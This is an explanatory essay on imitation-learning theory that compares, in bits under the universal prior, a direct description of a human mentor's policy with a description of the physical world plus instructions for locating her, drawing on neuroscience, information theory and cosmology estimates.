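# Describing a human mentor directly or by locating the human in a model of the world

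## What are the two ways to write down a person's policy?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns how to act by watching a mentor (also called a demonstrator or advisor) who already knows how. Some agents simply copy the mentor. Others pursue a goal of their own and turn to the mentor when they cannot tell whether an action is safe. Both need a model of the mentor that predicts what this person would do in new situations. In theoretical work, that model is usually a computer program.

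Two different programs could compute a person's policy. One describes the person directly, including what she remembers, what she wants, and how she gets from what she sees to what she does. The other describes the world, starting from the laws of physics, and adds instructions for finding her in it. The second program is less direct, but it may be shorter, because the laws of physics can be written down briefly and a human mind probably can't. If it is shorter, the standard theory assigns it more credence. A version of the same choice comes up when developers train an AI to report what it knows, because the AI may end up simulating a human's answers instead.

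### Policies and their lengths

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations and actions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines it over the whole history, not just the latest observation, so a policy can describe a mentor who learns, gets tired or holds a grudge.

In the toy example, a mentor handles client relations at a high-end travel agency. When one of three fussy clients wants a restaurant, she sends the restaurant team four yes-or-no answers: whether it should have vegetarian options, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialties, and be Instagrammable. For each client and each question, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Twelve probabilities, each with three possible values, therefore determine her whole policy. That makes 3^12 = 531,441 possible policies, so specifying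 hers takes about 19 bits. A real person's policy is harder to specify this way.

If a mentor doesn't fit a form with twelve blanks, the general way to write down their policy is as a program that computes it. The description length is the number of bits in that program on some fixed universal computer (one that can run any program, given a translation). Changing the computer changes description lengths by at most a constant. If computer A can imitate computer B using a 500-bit interpreter, then anything that can be described on B has a description at most 500 bits longer on A. That difference is negligible for a billion-bit description, but it can determine which of two descriptions is shorter when their lengths are within a few hundred bits of each other. Cohen and colleagues admit that they know of no clear criterion for choosing a language, so they do not claim to have solved the problem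 of where prior beliefs should come from.

A program's length also doesn't determine its running time. A program of a few lines can run for longer than the universe has existed, and a program that computes a universe will run that long. Cohen and colleagues mention the option of admitting only programs that run in linear time, which would let a computer run their imitator in principle.

The universal prior turns lengths into degrees of belief: a program of L bits gets a weight of about 2^(−L). This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A program 10 bits longer therefore weighs 2^10 = 1,024 times less, about a thousand. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, writes the prior for a string x as

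M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p. The sum means that a string, or a policy, collects weight from every program that computes it. If a description of the person and a description of the world happened to compute exactly the same policy, their weights would add up, and the shorter program would supply nearly all of the total.

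Why does an agent with a mentor need such a prior at all? Because its record of the mentor is finite. After a hundred recorded actions there is a policy that matches all hundred and then jumps out of the window on the next, and the record alone cannot rule it out. Something has to make that policy count for less from the start. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues begins with a positive weight on every policy in a countable class, and each time the mentor acts it multiplies the weight of each policy by the probability that the policy gave to that action:

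w(π | history) ∝ w(π) × Π π(mentor's action at step k | history before step k),

where the product runs over the steps on which the mentor chose. It then takes the few policies with the most weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Where those policies disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent spends the remainder on a query: it hands the decision to the mentor and learns from the answer. So the prior affects the agent's predictions and also how often it has to ask.

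All of this depends on realizability, the assumption that the mentor's true policy has positive weight in the prior. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, states this assumption explicitly. With the universal prior, realizability holds as long as some program computes the mentor's policy, and the length of that program determines how much weight the policy gets.

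### The two programs

A direct description specifies the mentor's own cognition. It takes the history as input, computes how a mind like hers would interpret it, and returns a probability for each possible next action. It contains no information about stars or chemistry beyond what she knows about them. Leuenberger similarly treats a human's policy as an encoding of the brain's state, detailed enough to capture the strategy the brain is using.

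A located description contains the laws of the world, a starting state, and instructions for finding the mentor and reading off what she does. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, splits it into two programs. The first takes no input and computes a universe, which he pictures as an enormous data file, like a high-resolution film of everything from the big bang onwards. The second takes this file and returns one observer's stream of observations. Here the bridge rule is the full rule that leads from the state of the world to one observer's inputs and outputs, and the locator is the part of it that specifies which piece of the world is the mentor. The bridge rule does more than extract a stretch of the file, as Leuenberger points out. It can perform any computation on the data, and it would need to, because it has to turn the positions of a great many particles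 into "she pressed the left-hand button".

Hutter's pair of programs outputs a single stream, but a policy must specify how the mentor would act after every history. If the laws involve chance, the program can easily do this by going through the runs that the laws allow, keeping those in which the mentor's inputs and outputs match the given history, and returning the probability of each next action among them. A deterministic world has only one run, so the program needs an extra instruction for histories that never occur in it. That instruction might be to overwrite what the mentor sees and let the physics continue from there. It is probably short, but it makes the program longer.

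*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* argues that, as long as the computer's walls stay intact, a model of the world outside the computer, conditioned on the walls staying intact, can be called the true model just as well as one that includes the computer. This is its reply to the objection that it may seem odd for a program inside the agent to compute a world that contains the agent.

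The length of a located description is then a sum:

located length = laws + initial state or random seed + history bits + bridge rule.

Hutter lists five ingredients: initial conditions, the evolution of the state, the localization of the observer, random noise, and the observer's powers of perception. Localization and perception together make up the bridge rule. The history bits specify the noise. They single out our history among all those that the laws of physics allow, and their number is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the laws gave to what happened, so every fair coin toss adds one bit. The total is the same whether the program lists the outcomes or leaves them open. Listing 100 tosses makes the program 100 bits longer. A program without the list spreads its probability over 2^100 sequences and gives only 2^(−100) to the right one, which is equivalent to 100 extra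 bits.

Leaving the bridge rule out of the sum would invalidate the comparison, as an example from Hutter shows. If the binary numbers are written in order as one endless string (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), every finite pattern appears somewhere in it, including a complete record of our universe. The program that prints the string is very short, but specifying where the record starts takes about as many bits as writing it out. The program plays the role of the laws and the location plays the role of the bridge rule, so a sum without the bridge rule would miss nearly all of the description's length.

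A program can combine the two kinds of description. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has worried about located descriptions since *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), describes a mixed form in the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The shortest model of a human might run some program X, then run X's output as a second program. X could be a world with a bridge rule attached, and its output could be a specification of the mentor's mind. Once X has produced that specification, the model works like a direct description. But it still counts as a located description when measuring its length in bits, because it has to contain the laws, the history and the bridge rule that produce the specification.

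### An invented example

This invented example is small enough that the bits can be counted. A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and the rule assigns a new value to each combination, so 8 bits specify the rule. Suppose the row starts as all zeros except for a seed of 20 adjacent cells, and at some point in the first million steps a 400-cell pattern appears with no visible regularity. The pattern represents the mentor. The cells just outside its two edges are its observations, and the task is to predict what it does next.

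The direct description copies out the 400-bit pattern and adds the 8-bit rule so that it can run the pattern forward, for a total of 408 bits. The located description gives the rule (8 bits), the seed (20 bits), the time (20 bits, since 2^20 is about a million) and the position (21 bits), for a total of 69 bits. The position takes 21 bits because influence travels at most one cell per step in either direction, so after a million steps the seed can have affected about two million cells. Both programs also need some fixed code for running an automaton, and the located one needs a little more for counting the steps and cutting out the pattern. Even if that extra code takes 100 bits, the located description is 239 bits shorter. Without the extra code, the gap is 339 bits, which gives the located description about 10^102 times as much weight under the universal prior.

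The located description is this short only because the pattern actually arose this way. With 69 bits, one can point to at most 2^69 of the 2^400 possible patterns. A pattern made by tossing 400 coins would have at most a 2^(−331) chance of appearing at any of those addresses, so copying it out would be about the best one could do. Leuenberger draws the same distinction between a mind-state assembled at random and one that existed in history.

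He also assumes that physics is deterministic, "for the sake of simplicity", and leaves other universes to later work. A small change to the automaton shows how large this assumption is. Suppose a fair coin resets one cell at every step, close enough to where the pattern will form for the effects to reach it. The rule and the seed no longer determine the pattern, so the located description must also include one history bit for each toss that leaves its own trace in the pattern.

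| Tosses that leave a trace | Located description | Direct description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 bits | 408 bits |
| 100 | 169 bits | 408 bits |
| 339 | 408 bits | 408 bits |
| 400 or more | about 469 bits | 408 bits |

The number of history bits stops growing at 400 because there are only 2^400 patterns of this size. Once the noise has made them all equally likely, each has a probability of 2^(−400), and further tosses don't change that. The located description is then 61 bits longer than the direct one, because it still specifies a seed, a time and a position that no longer give any information about the pattern. Tosses after the pattern has formed don't affect the comparison, since both programs have to predict them and do so equally badly.

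Data that looks like noise may follow a simple rule. Hutter gives the example of a string that begins 11001001000011111101 and could pass for a series of coin tosses. A model that treats it as coin tosses is very simple but needs one bit to encode each digit. The string is the start of π in binary, and a model that computes π has a somewhat longer program but needs no extra bits for the digits, so its total description is shorter once the string is long enough. If the coin in the automaton followed the digits of π, the history bits would shrink to the few needed to specify that rule, and the located description would regain its advantage.

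The direct description can also be shorter than 408 bits if the pattern has some order in it. Suppose the 400 cells were one block of 20 repeated 20 times. The direct description would then need only 33 bits: 20 for the block, 5 for the number of repeats and 8 for the rule. That is less than half of what the located description needs even without any noise. So which description of a person is shorter depends a good deal on how much order there is in that person.

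## How many bits does a direct description of a person take?

Estimates of the information in a person range from about 10^9 bits to more than 10^15. Some of the spread is real disagreement, but most comes from counting different things: what is in the brain, what the person would do, or what someone needs to know about the person for a particular task.

### What there is to count

The state of a brain is everything about it at one moment, down to the molecules. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) puts the physical upper limit for a surface the size of a brain's at 8×10^67 bits. That limit is about 53 orders of magnitude above the number of synapses in a brain, so it has no practical bearing on the question.

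Most of the state makes no difference to what the person does. Two brains with slightly different wiring have the same policy if they would act with the same probabilities in every situation. Simulating the brain gives the policy, so describing the policy never takes more bits than describing the state plus some fixed code for running the simulation, and it may take far fewer.

It is hard to say how many fewer bits. Any program that computes the policy gives an upper bound on the description length, but proving a lower bound requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can do that. Nearly all the numbers below are upper bounds or guesses.

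A policy that is only close enough for some task can be shorter again. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives the smallest number of bits for a given amount of error:

R(D) = min I(A; Â), over all descriptions with average error at most D.

Here A is what the mentor would do, Â is what the description predicts, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that one gives about the other. Suppose her job is 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no cases, with yes and no equally likely in each before anyone has seen her answers. If the description gets a fraction D of the cases wrong, the formula becomes 1 − H(D) bits per case, where H(D) = −D log2 D − (1−D) log2(1−D). Getting every case right takes 1,000 bits. Getting 1% wrong takes about 919 bits, 10% about 531, and 25% about 189. Getting half wrong takes none, because a coin toss would be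 right just as often.

The formula averages over all possible mentors. For one particular mentor, the corresponding quantity is the length of the shortest program whose predictions stay within the tolerance.

The number of bits also depends on which errors count. The biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) faced this problem in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* when they tried to measure how much information there is in human behaviour. Recording the movement of someone scratching her toe in microns gives more bits than recording it in centimetres, and the right precision depends on the task. For a typist, hitting a different key is a different action, but holding the key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 is noise. An agent that asks its mentor about dangerous actions needs a stricter measure than average error, because a description could be right 99.9% of the time and still get the one disastrous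 decision wrong.

### Synapses

The usual way to estimate how much information a brain holds is to count its synapses, the contacts through which one neuron signals to another, and multiply by the number of bits each one holds. Zheng and Meister use 10^14 synapses and 5 bits per synapse, which gives 5×10^14 bits.

The 5 bits come from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015). Bartol, Bromer and colleagues reconstructed a piece of hippocampus from electron microscope images and looked for places where a single axon makes two or more contacts with the same dendrite (a receiving branch of another neuron). Such contacts have been through the same history of signals, so they ought to have the same strength. Strength correlates closely with size, so any difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strengths. The more precisely the brain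 sets strengths, the more of them one can tell apart, and 5 bits corresponds to 32 distinguishable strengths.

Both factors are uncertain. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or only 4 to 10 distinguishable states, for each dendritic spine, the small bump on a dendrite where such a contact sits. The number of synapses could be ten times higher, since *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* gives a range of 10^14 to 10^15. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range of 2×10^14 to 5×10^15 bits.

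This leaves out where the synapses connect. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts that separately. If a new synapse could go to any of N targets, its location takes up to log2 N bits. With all of the brain's 86 billion neurons as possible targets, that is up to 36 bits, seven times as many as for the strength. With only a thousand targets within reach, it is up to 10 bits. A full wiring list could therefore be several times longer than the list of strengths. But the same paper distinguishes between what an ideal observer could read from the synapses and what the network can store and retrieve in its own firing, and a policy only has to include differences that can affect behaviour.

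Multiplying synapses by bits also has a bigger problem in the other direction, because it counts every combination of strengths as a possible brain. Nearly all of those combinations would not be a working brain, let alone a person. Zheng and Meister point this out and call their own figure a vast overestimate.

Lasting memories may not be stored in synapses. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, lists some of the evidence. The hippocampus replaces most of its spines every two weeks, and fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid an odour still avoid it after metamorphosis, even though the relevant synapses break down in the process. Cook suggests instead, openly as speculation, that patterns of gene activity in the cell nucleus hold the memories. This would undermine the synapse count, but not the estimates below that count the information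 entering a brain, because they don't depend on where the brain stores it.

In a 2021 comment under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano wrote that the prior probability of the correct demonstrator is probably below 2^(−10^14). He was worried about a case in which the number of queries grows as one over that probability. He gave no calculation, but 10^14 synapses at one bit each would give the same exponent, which is within a factor of five of Zheng and Meister's estimate.

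If his number comes from the synapse count, it doesn't support his claim. Under the universal prior, a probability below 2^(−10^14) means that even the shortest program for the mentor's policy takes more than about 10^14 bits. His claim therefore needs a lower bound on the program's length, but counting synapses can only give an upper bound. Later in the same exchange he supposes models of a trillion bits, a hundred times shorter, so he probably didn't mean 10^14 as a careful estimate.

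### Genes and a lifetime of input

We can get a tighter upper bound by counting the information that went into the brain. Some of it is inherited. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four kinds, so it takes 2 bits to specify, for a total of 6×10^9 bits. Zheng and Meister consider this a large overestimate of what heredity contributes to the brain, because it assumes that every base affects the wiring independently.

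A genome of six billion bits can lay out 10^14 synapses because it reuses the same instructions. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types. The cells of each type are spread evenly across the retina, and the types determine which cells connect. A change to one gene can therefore alter the same kind of connection in thousands of places. A program would do this with a loop, which takes hardly more code to run a million times than to run twice.

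The genome describes the machinery for learning but not what the person has learned. It also works only inside a cell, so a computer couldn't run it as it stands. A direct description that starts from the genome must therefore include the rules of chemistry by which a fertilized egg becomes a brain. Those rules are probably short compared with 6×10^9 bits, even if simulating them would take a long time.

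*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) gives the classic estimate of how much information a normal adult retains from experience. Some of its methods use measured rates at which people take information into long-term memory and lose it, and others use how much information people need for tasks that rely on memory. The estimates are around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, which works out to a net gain of about half a bit per second over 70 years. This leaves out everything inherited, and probably also much that memory tests don't measure, such as temperament or a way of walking.

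Zheng and Meister arrive at a higher number by ignoring forgetting. They start from the estimate that people process about 10 bits per second whatever they are doing. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and each character carries only about 1 bit because English is so predictable. Memory contests measure more directly how fast people take in information. A shuffled deck of 52 cards can be in 52! orders, or about 2^226, and the 2018 record holder memorized one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. The record for binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second.

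A hundred years is about 3.2×10^9 seconds. At 10 bits per second, day and night, a person would take in 3×10^10 bits, a little under 4 gigabytes. At the card champion's rate, the total would be 5.6×10^10 bits, so the choice of rate hardly matters. Adding the genome to the lower figure gives about 3.6×10^10 bits, roughly 1/14,000 of the synapse count.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the figure of 10 bits per second omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, calculated that posture alone would take about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with 10 positions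 each, sampled 10 times a second. This calculation treats every posture as equally likely at every moment, although someone sitting at a desk barely moves in a tenth of a second. Even at 465 bits per second, a century comes to 1.5×10^12 bits, about 340 times less than the synapse count.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the figure of 10 bits per second but reads it as the rate of high-level choices only. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times per second which face to turn, and the rate doesn't count the grip, the muscle movements or the corrections by touch. Leaving those out does no harm for an agent that only sees which button its mentor presses. Jiang finds that the rate also leaves out shared background, which is more relevant to a policy. A short sentence can mean a lot because speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation,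 and the rate covers only what the sentence adds. A program that has to speak for the mentor needs that background too. The lifetime total includes it only if it also came in at 10 bits per second or through the genes.

That condition is the weak point of the estimate. The senses deliver around 10^9 bits per second, and people may learn from input they never notice. Zheng and Meister reply that nobody has made a convincing proposal for how much of this input the brain could retain, and they work through a case where it retained some. Kittens raised among vertical stripes see edges across only about 40 degrees of orientation, instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganizes to match. Learning the new range perfectly would take log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. But that is one statistic in one part of the brain, and it isn't much of a guide to how someone picks up an accent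 or learns to read faces. Still, unnoticed learning would have to run at about 160,000 bits per second for a century to fill 5×10^14 bits. The lifetime figure could easily be ten times too low because of unnoticed learning, but the corrected figure would still be far below the synapse count.

### Compressing a person

A plain simulation of a person would consist of a very long list, such as a list of synapse strengths, and a short piece of code to run it. Christiano's two-stage program, which prints a second program and then runs it, can be much shorter. Like a self-extracting archive, it generates the full list when it runs, so the list doesn't have to be written out in advance. Christiano takes it as clear that this saves bits for a human, because humans are compressible. The second-stage simulation then takes more bits to write out than the whole program that prints it, even though the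 simulation is only part of what that program computes.

The genome and an upbringing are the natural material for the first stage, since they produced the person. But the program can't replay everything that reached her senses, because at 10^9 bits per second a century of input is 3×10^18 bits, about 6,000 times the length of the synapse list. It would have to contain a summary of what she retained, with a rule for how each item changed her brain. No one knows how to write such a rule, and the 3.6×10^10 bits don't include its length.

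Chance is missing too. If two people with the same genes and experiences would still have different wiring, the program has to record how the chance events turned out, wherever they affect behaviour. This might be the strongest argument for a figure near 10^14, because a random detail in the wiring could slightly shift the probability of some action in some unusual situation. The exact policy would then depend on that detail, even though no task does. If there were one such detail for every synapse, the exact policy could take 10^14 bits while a very good imitation took 10^10 or 10^11. Nobody has measured how much of the wiring is like this, so the length of the exact policy remains much less certain than that of a good approximation.

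Describing people in general once, and then adding what is particular to the mentor, can also save bits when the agent has already learned the general part from other evidence. If two people differ at one base pair in a thousand, recording where and how they differ takes about 4×10^7 bits, 1/150 as many as a whole genome. People also share much of what they learn, such as a language or what a restaurant is for. Without that earlier learning, the program for a single mentor is no shorter, because it has to include the general part too. Christiano allows for conditioning on other evidence in the comment with the 10^14 figure, where he says one would want to condition on relevant facts until the probability of the correct demonstrator became acceptably high. Even if only 4×10^7 bits remained, though, the probability would still be 2^(−40,000,000).

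### A mentor with one narrow task

A direct description takes far fewer bits if the mentor only has to do one thing. The restaurant policy at the travel agency took 19 bits given the form with its twelve blanks, and the form itself would add some more. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that in successful training runs on a robot task, an imitator that had to remember something while it worked carried about 2 bits across a gap in what the robot could observe. That figure measures only the memory in use, and a description of the policy would also need to include the network that uses it.

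Models of neural circuits suggest the upper end. Zheng and Meister cite one with 2,000 neurons that reproduces much of how macaques make simple perceptual decisions. If every neuron in it connected to every other, listing the connections at 5 bits each would take 2×10^7 bits. They estimate that recognizing objects in photographs, a more demanding task, takes the equivalent of a few square millimetres of cortex, or roughly a hundredth of a cubic centimetre. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a density of 1 to 1.5×10^12 bits per cubic centimetre, so that volume would hold about 10^10 bits. Like any figure based on counting synapses, this includes waste.

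The length of a direct description depends greatly on what the mentor receives. If the client and the question arrive as ticks on a form, tens of bits may be enough. If clients write emails, the description must include the mentor's knowledge of a language and a fair amount about the world the clients are writing about. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* repeats a figure of about 4×10^6 bits for a language, without showing the calculation.

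All of these figures also depend on the mentor sticking to the task. Her exact policy covers every history, including those in which a client threatens her or the building catches fire, and no short form can capture what she would do in those cases. The narrow range in the last rows of the table is for an approximate policy that may be wrong about everything outside the job.

| What the estimate counts | Calculation | Bits | What it leaves out |
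|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of all synapses | 10^14 × 5 bits | 5×10^14 (range 2×10^14 to 5×10^15) | Where synapses connect; any order among them |
| Christiano's "correct demonstrator" | None given | More than 10^14 | – |
| A century of posture, at the rate from Paradromics | 465 bits/s × 3.2×10^9 s | 1.5×10^12 | How predictable posture is |
| Genome plus a century of input | 6×10^9 + 3×10^10 | 3.6×10^10 | Unnoticed learning, chance, the rule for building the brain |
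| A century of input | 10 bits/s × 3.2×10^9 s | 3×10^10 | Inherited machinery, forgetting, unnoticed learning |
| Genome | 3×10^9 × 2 bits | 6×10^9 | Everything learned; the chemistry that reads it |
| What an adult remembers (Landauer) | Rates of intake and loss; demands of memory tasks | About 10^9 | Inherited machinery, much unconscious habit |
| One narrow task, simple inputs | From the 12-blank form to a 2,000-neuron circuit | About 20 to 2×10^7 | Everything outside the task; at the low end, the form itself |
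| One narrow task that requires recognizing images | About 0.01 cm³ of cortex | Up to about 10^10 | Everything outside the task; any order among the synapses |

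## How many bits does it take to describe the world and find the person in it?

A located description needs the laws of physics, an address, a bridge rule, and possibly history bits. The laws fit on a few pages, and the address of any cubic centimetre in the observable universe fits on one line, so together they take up less space than a small photo. The number of history bits could be zero or many billions, depending mostly on whether anything in the world happens by chance.

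### The laws and their constants

Hutter estimates the length of the laws of physics by counting pages. The equations of the standard model (the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity) and of general relativity, together with their measured constants, fill about one page. Defining the symbols takes a second page, and the underlying mathematics takes a third. He estimates that a program that simulates a universe would take around ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). He suspects that the shortest such program is about a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits.

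He presents both numbers as quick guesses. They also cover two theories that physicists haven't managed to combine, so the true laws could be shorter or longer. He estimates that string theory, one candidate for combining them, is about the same length. Its equations are more elegant, but it has to specify the shape of its extra dimensions.

A figure of 500 bits also circulates online, but it is probably too low, because the physical constants alone could take that many. Physicists count about 26 dimensionless constants that no accepted theory explains, and the program has to include some number of digits of each. It needs more digits if it has more data to predict, because more data can reveal smaller errors. For n observations and a model in which small errors have small effects, Hutter gives ½ log2 n bits per constant, plus a fixed amount. A person's senses take in about 3×10^18 bits in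 a century, and using that number for n gives 31 bits per constant, or about 800 bits for all 26.

In a chaotic world without randomness, small errors have large effects. If the effect of an error in a constant doubled every day, a program that had to reproduce 14 billion years of actual events would need one more bit of precision for each day, or about 5×10^12 bits. Those bits would be in the digits of the constants, even though the laws would look short on paper. The program could avoid this only if a short formula produced the digits, as one does for π.

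Our laws of physics may also not be as short as laws can be. *Likelihood criteria for the universe* (López-Rubio, 2022) cites work on universes without the weak interaction, the force behind some kinds of radioactive decay. Such universes could apparently support intelligent life, and their laws would be shorter than ours. So we have to measure the length of our laws instead of deducing it from the simplest world with people in it.

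### The initial state

Listing the state of every particle today would be hopeless. *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound for Complexity, Quantum Information* puts the information capacity of the universe at about 10^122 bits, so the universe couldn't hold a longer list of independent numbers. A program can instead start from the early universe, which may have been far simpler.

The physicist Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, gives two reasons to think it does. First, cosmologists usually model the early density of matter as a random field with the same statistics at every place and in every direction. All the possible fields can then be described together by one function, the correlation between the densities at two points, which depends only on the distance between them. Second, defining a field theory also defines its vacuum,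 the lowest-energy state, so the vacuum needs almost no further description. Tegmark explicitly assumes that the universe began in a state like that, in which case describing the initial state would add little to the description of the laws.

The number of bits needed to describe the world depends on quantum mechanics. In classical physics, a perfectly uniform universe stays uniform, so galaxies and people never form. A classical program would therefore have to list the small irregularities that grew into galaxies, or generate them from a formula. In quantum mechanics, the uncertainty principle rules out perfect uniformity. The simple initial state is a superposition of many slightly uneven ones, and gravity turns the unevenness into stars and planets. The wavefunction, the mathematical description of the whole superposition, then contains an Earth in one place, an Earth a metre further north,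 and so on.

According to *Law without law* (2017), the laws, the initial state and the elapsed time are in principle enough to compute today's quantum state. Chaos doesn't prevent this calculation because, as Tegmark points out, the equation for the wavefunction is linear, so small errors in the wavefunction don't grow as they do in classical physics. The difficulty is in picking out just one of the many Earths in that state.

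### An address in space and time

The observable universe has a volume of about 3.6×10^86 cubic centimetres and has existed for about 4.4×10^17 seconds. Picking out one cubic centimetre at one second takes

log2(3.6×10^86) + log2(4.4×10^17) ≈ 287.5 + 58.6 ≈ 346 bits.

The finest grid that physicists usually consider has cells one Planck length wide (1.6×10^−35 metres) and time steps of one Planck time (5.4×10^−44 seconds). On that grid the sum is

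log2(8.5×10^184) + log2(8.2×10^60) ≈ 614 + 202 ≈ 817 bits.

The numbers are small because logarithms grow slowly. If the universe is a million times larger than the part we can see, the address gets only 20 bits longer.

Hutter finds an even shorter address by counting objects. He estimates that about 3×10^22 stars have ever existed. If they are listed by the date they formed, specifying the Sun's place in the list takes 75 bits. Picking the Earth from the eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one of 7 billion living people takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits. Picking from the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would take 37 bits instead of 33.

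Counting saves over 200 bits compared with coordinates, but the program then has to recognize stars, planets and people. The code to identify which particles make up a person would probably take more than 200 bits, so counting may not save anything overall. Hutter mentions coordinates as an alternative and considers the number of bits tiny in both cases.

Coordinates also need an origin. If the initial state is the same everywhere, as Tegmark assumes, it has no landmark to measure from. The program can then put the origin anywhere, such as at the mentor's desk, and specify the version of history in which her desk is there. This shortens the address but lengthens the description of the history by about as many bits.

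### From particles to keystrokes

A bridge rule also has to turn the output of the physics program into what the mentor saw and did. Hutter uses astronomy to show the trade-off between shorter laws and a longer bridge rule. In the geocentric model, the planets move around the Earth, so the output is close to what astronomers wrote in their tables. The heliocentric model gives positions relative to the Sun, so its bridge rule has to convert them into positions seen from a moving Earth. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better only if its laws saved more bits than the conversion added.

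The bridge rule has more to convert for a mentor. Suppose she types, and a wire carries the signal from her keyboard to a computer. The rule first needs a more exact address. Narrowing the location from a centimetre to a tenth of a millimetre takes 20 more bits, and narrowing the time from a second to a microsecond takes another 20, for a total of 386.

The rule then has to stay with the wire. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so a wire a tenth of a millimetre thick would move past a fixed point in about three billionths of a second. The rule could keep up by moving with the nearby atoms. At each step, it would add up the electric charge in the wire and compare the total with a threshold to get a 0 or a 1.

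The rule would then translate the key codes into the agent's format for actions. With 100 keys and no pattern in the translation, that takes up to log2(100!), or about 525 bits. The rule also has to read the mentor's screen, since a policy depends on what she has seen. Forty bits are enough to specify the screen's position relative to the wire, anywhere in the surrounding cubic metre, again to a tenth of a millimetre.

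The numbers in this rule come to about 1,000 bits. The code for following the wire, adding up the charge and decoding the screen would probably be longer. At Hutter's rate of 16,000 bits per page, three pages of code would take 48,000 bits.

Keystrokes are an easy case because the physics program already tracks electric charge, but it has no variable for a word or a frown. A rule that extracted speech from air vibrations would need a speech recognizer, which could take millions of bits. Pointing to a computer in the world that already transcribes what she says would take fewer bits, because the physics program simulates that computer anyway.

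Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, think that a bridge rule is likely to take more bits than the laws. They study agents that must find themselves in the physical world, and the rules they discuss map the wavefunction to a camera's pixels and the agent's commands to a robot's movements. For a mentor who types, their estimate is plausible if the laws take 16,000 bits, but less so if the laws take 160,000. It is more plausible for a mentor whose tone of voice matters.

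They also note that a bridge rule for a clump of dust in space would be about as short as one for a computer. Being a person doesn't make the mentor easier to find, so the description needs her full address, unless someone in the computed world has deliberately made a stream of data easy to read off.

| Part | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, including constants | Ten pages of code, perhaps a tenth of that after compression | 16,000 to 160,000 |
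| Constants alone | 26 × 31 bits | About 800 |
| Initial state | No count; depends on how symmetric the early universe was | Small, if Tegmark's assumption holds |
| Address by counting stars, planets and people | 75 + 3 + 33 bits | 111, plus code to recognize them |
| Address by coordinates, to a centimetre and a second | 287.5 + 58.6 bits | 346 |
| Address by coordinates, on the Planck grid | 614 + 202 bits | 817 |
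| Rest of the bridge rule, for keystrokes | A few pages of code | Tens of thousands |

Even with a generous allowance for the bridge rule, these parts probably stay below a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

### Events that happen by chance

That total is complete only if the laws and the initial state determine everything that happens and lead to just one history. Otherwise it must also include the bits for a list of the events that don't follow from them, which López-Rubio treats as a separate part of the description. In the extreme case, a single law stating that no event is predictable would be about as short as a law can be, but the list would have to contain everything that ever happened.

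Each random event with probability p adds log2(1/p) bits to the description of the world's history, or about 10 bits for a one-in-a-thousand event. Quantum theory treats a vast number of events as random, which Hutter says gives otherwise elegant theories "huge additive constants".

If every quantum outcome occurs in its own branch of the world, the world takes fewer bits to describe, but finding a particular person in it takes more. Tegmark considers an experiment in which a physicist measures the spins of n silver atoms, each equally likely to be up or down, and writes 1 for up and 0 for down. If the wavefunction collapses to a single outcome each time, every measurement adds 1 bit to the description of the universe. If it never collapses, the measurements add nothing to that description, because the wavefunction contains every possible list of results. But it still takes n bits to describe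 the list that one particular version of the physicist is holding.

A located description of the mentor needs the same number of history bits whether the wavefunction collapses or branches deterministically. The bits record how the random events turned out if it collapses, and are part of her address if it branches. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* similarly points out that a program that prints an entire multiverse can be short, but one that prints only the Earth needs a huge number of extra bits to find it.

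The history would take almost no bits to describe if quantum randomness were only apparent, like the automaton's coin when it followed the digits of π. Hutter reports that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for this view, and adds that physicists could predict every quantum event if they found the pseudorandom generator. López-Rubio uses the same possibility to argue that, if simpler universes are more likely, pseudorandom ones should be more likely than a truly random one like ours.

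That may be right before anyone has made an observation, but the generator also has to match what happened. By the same kind of counting argument as for the automaton, the chance that some program shorter than 900 bits prints the results of 1,000 truly random fifty-fifty measurements is less than 2^(−100). So if the randomness is real, preferring simple worlds can't remove the bits needed to describe the history.

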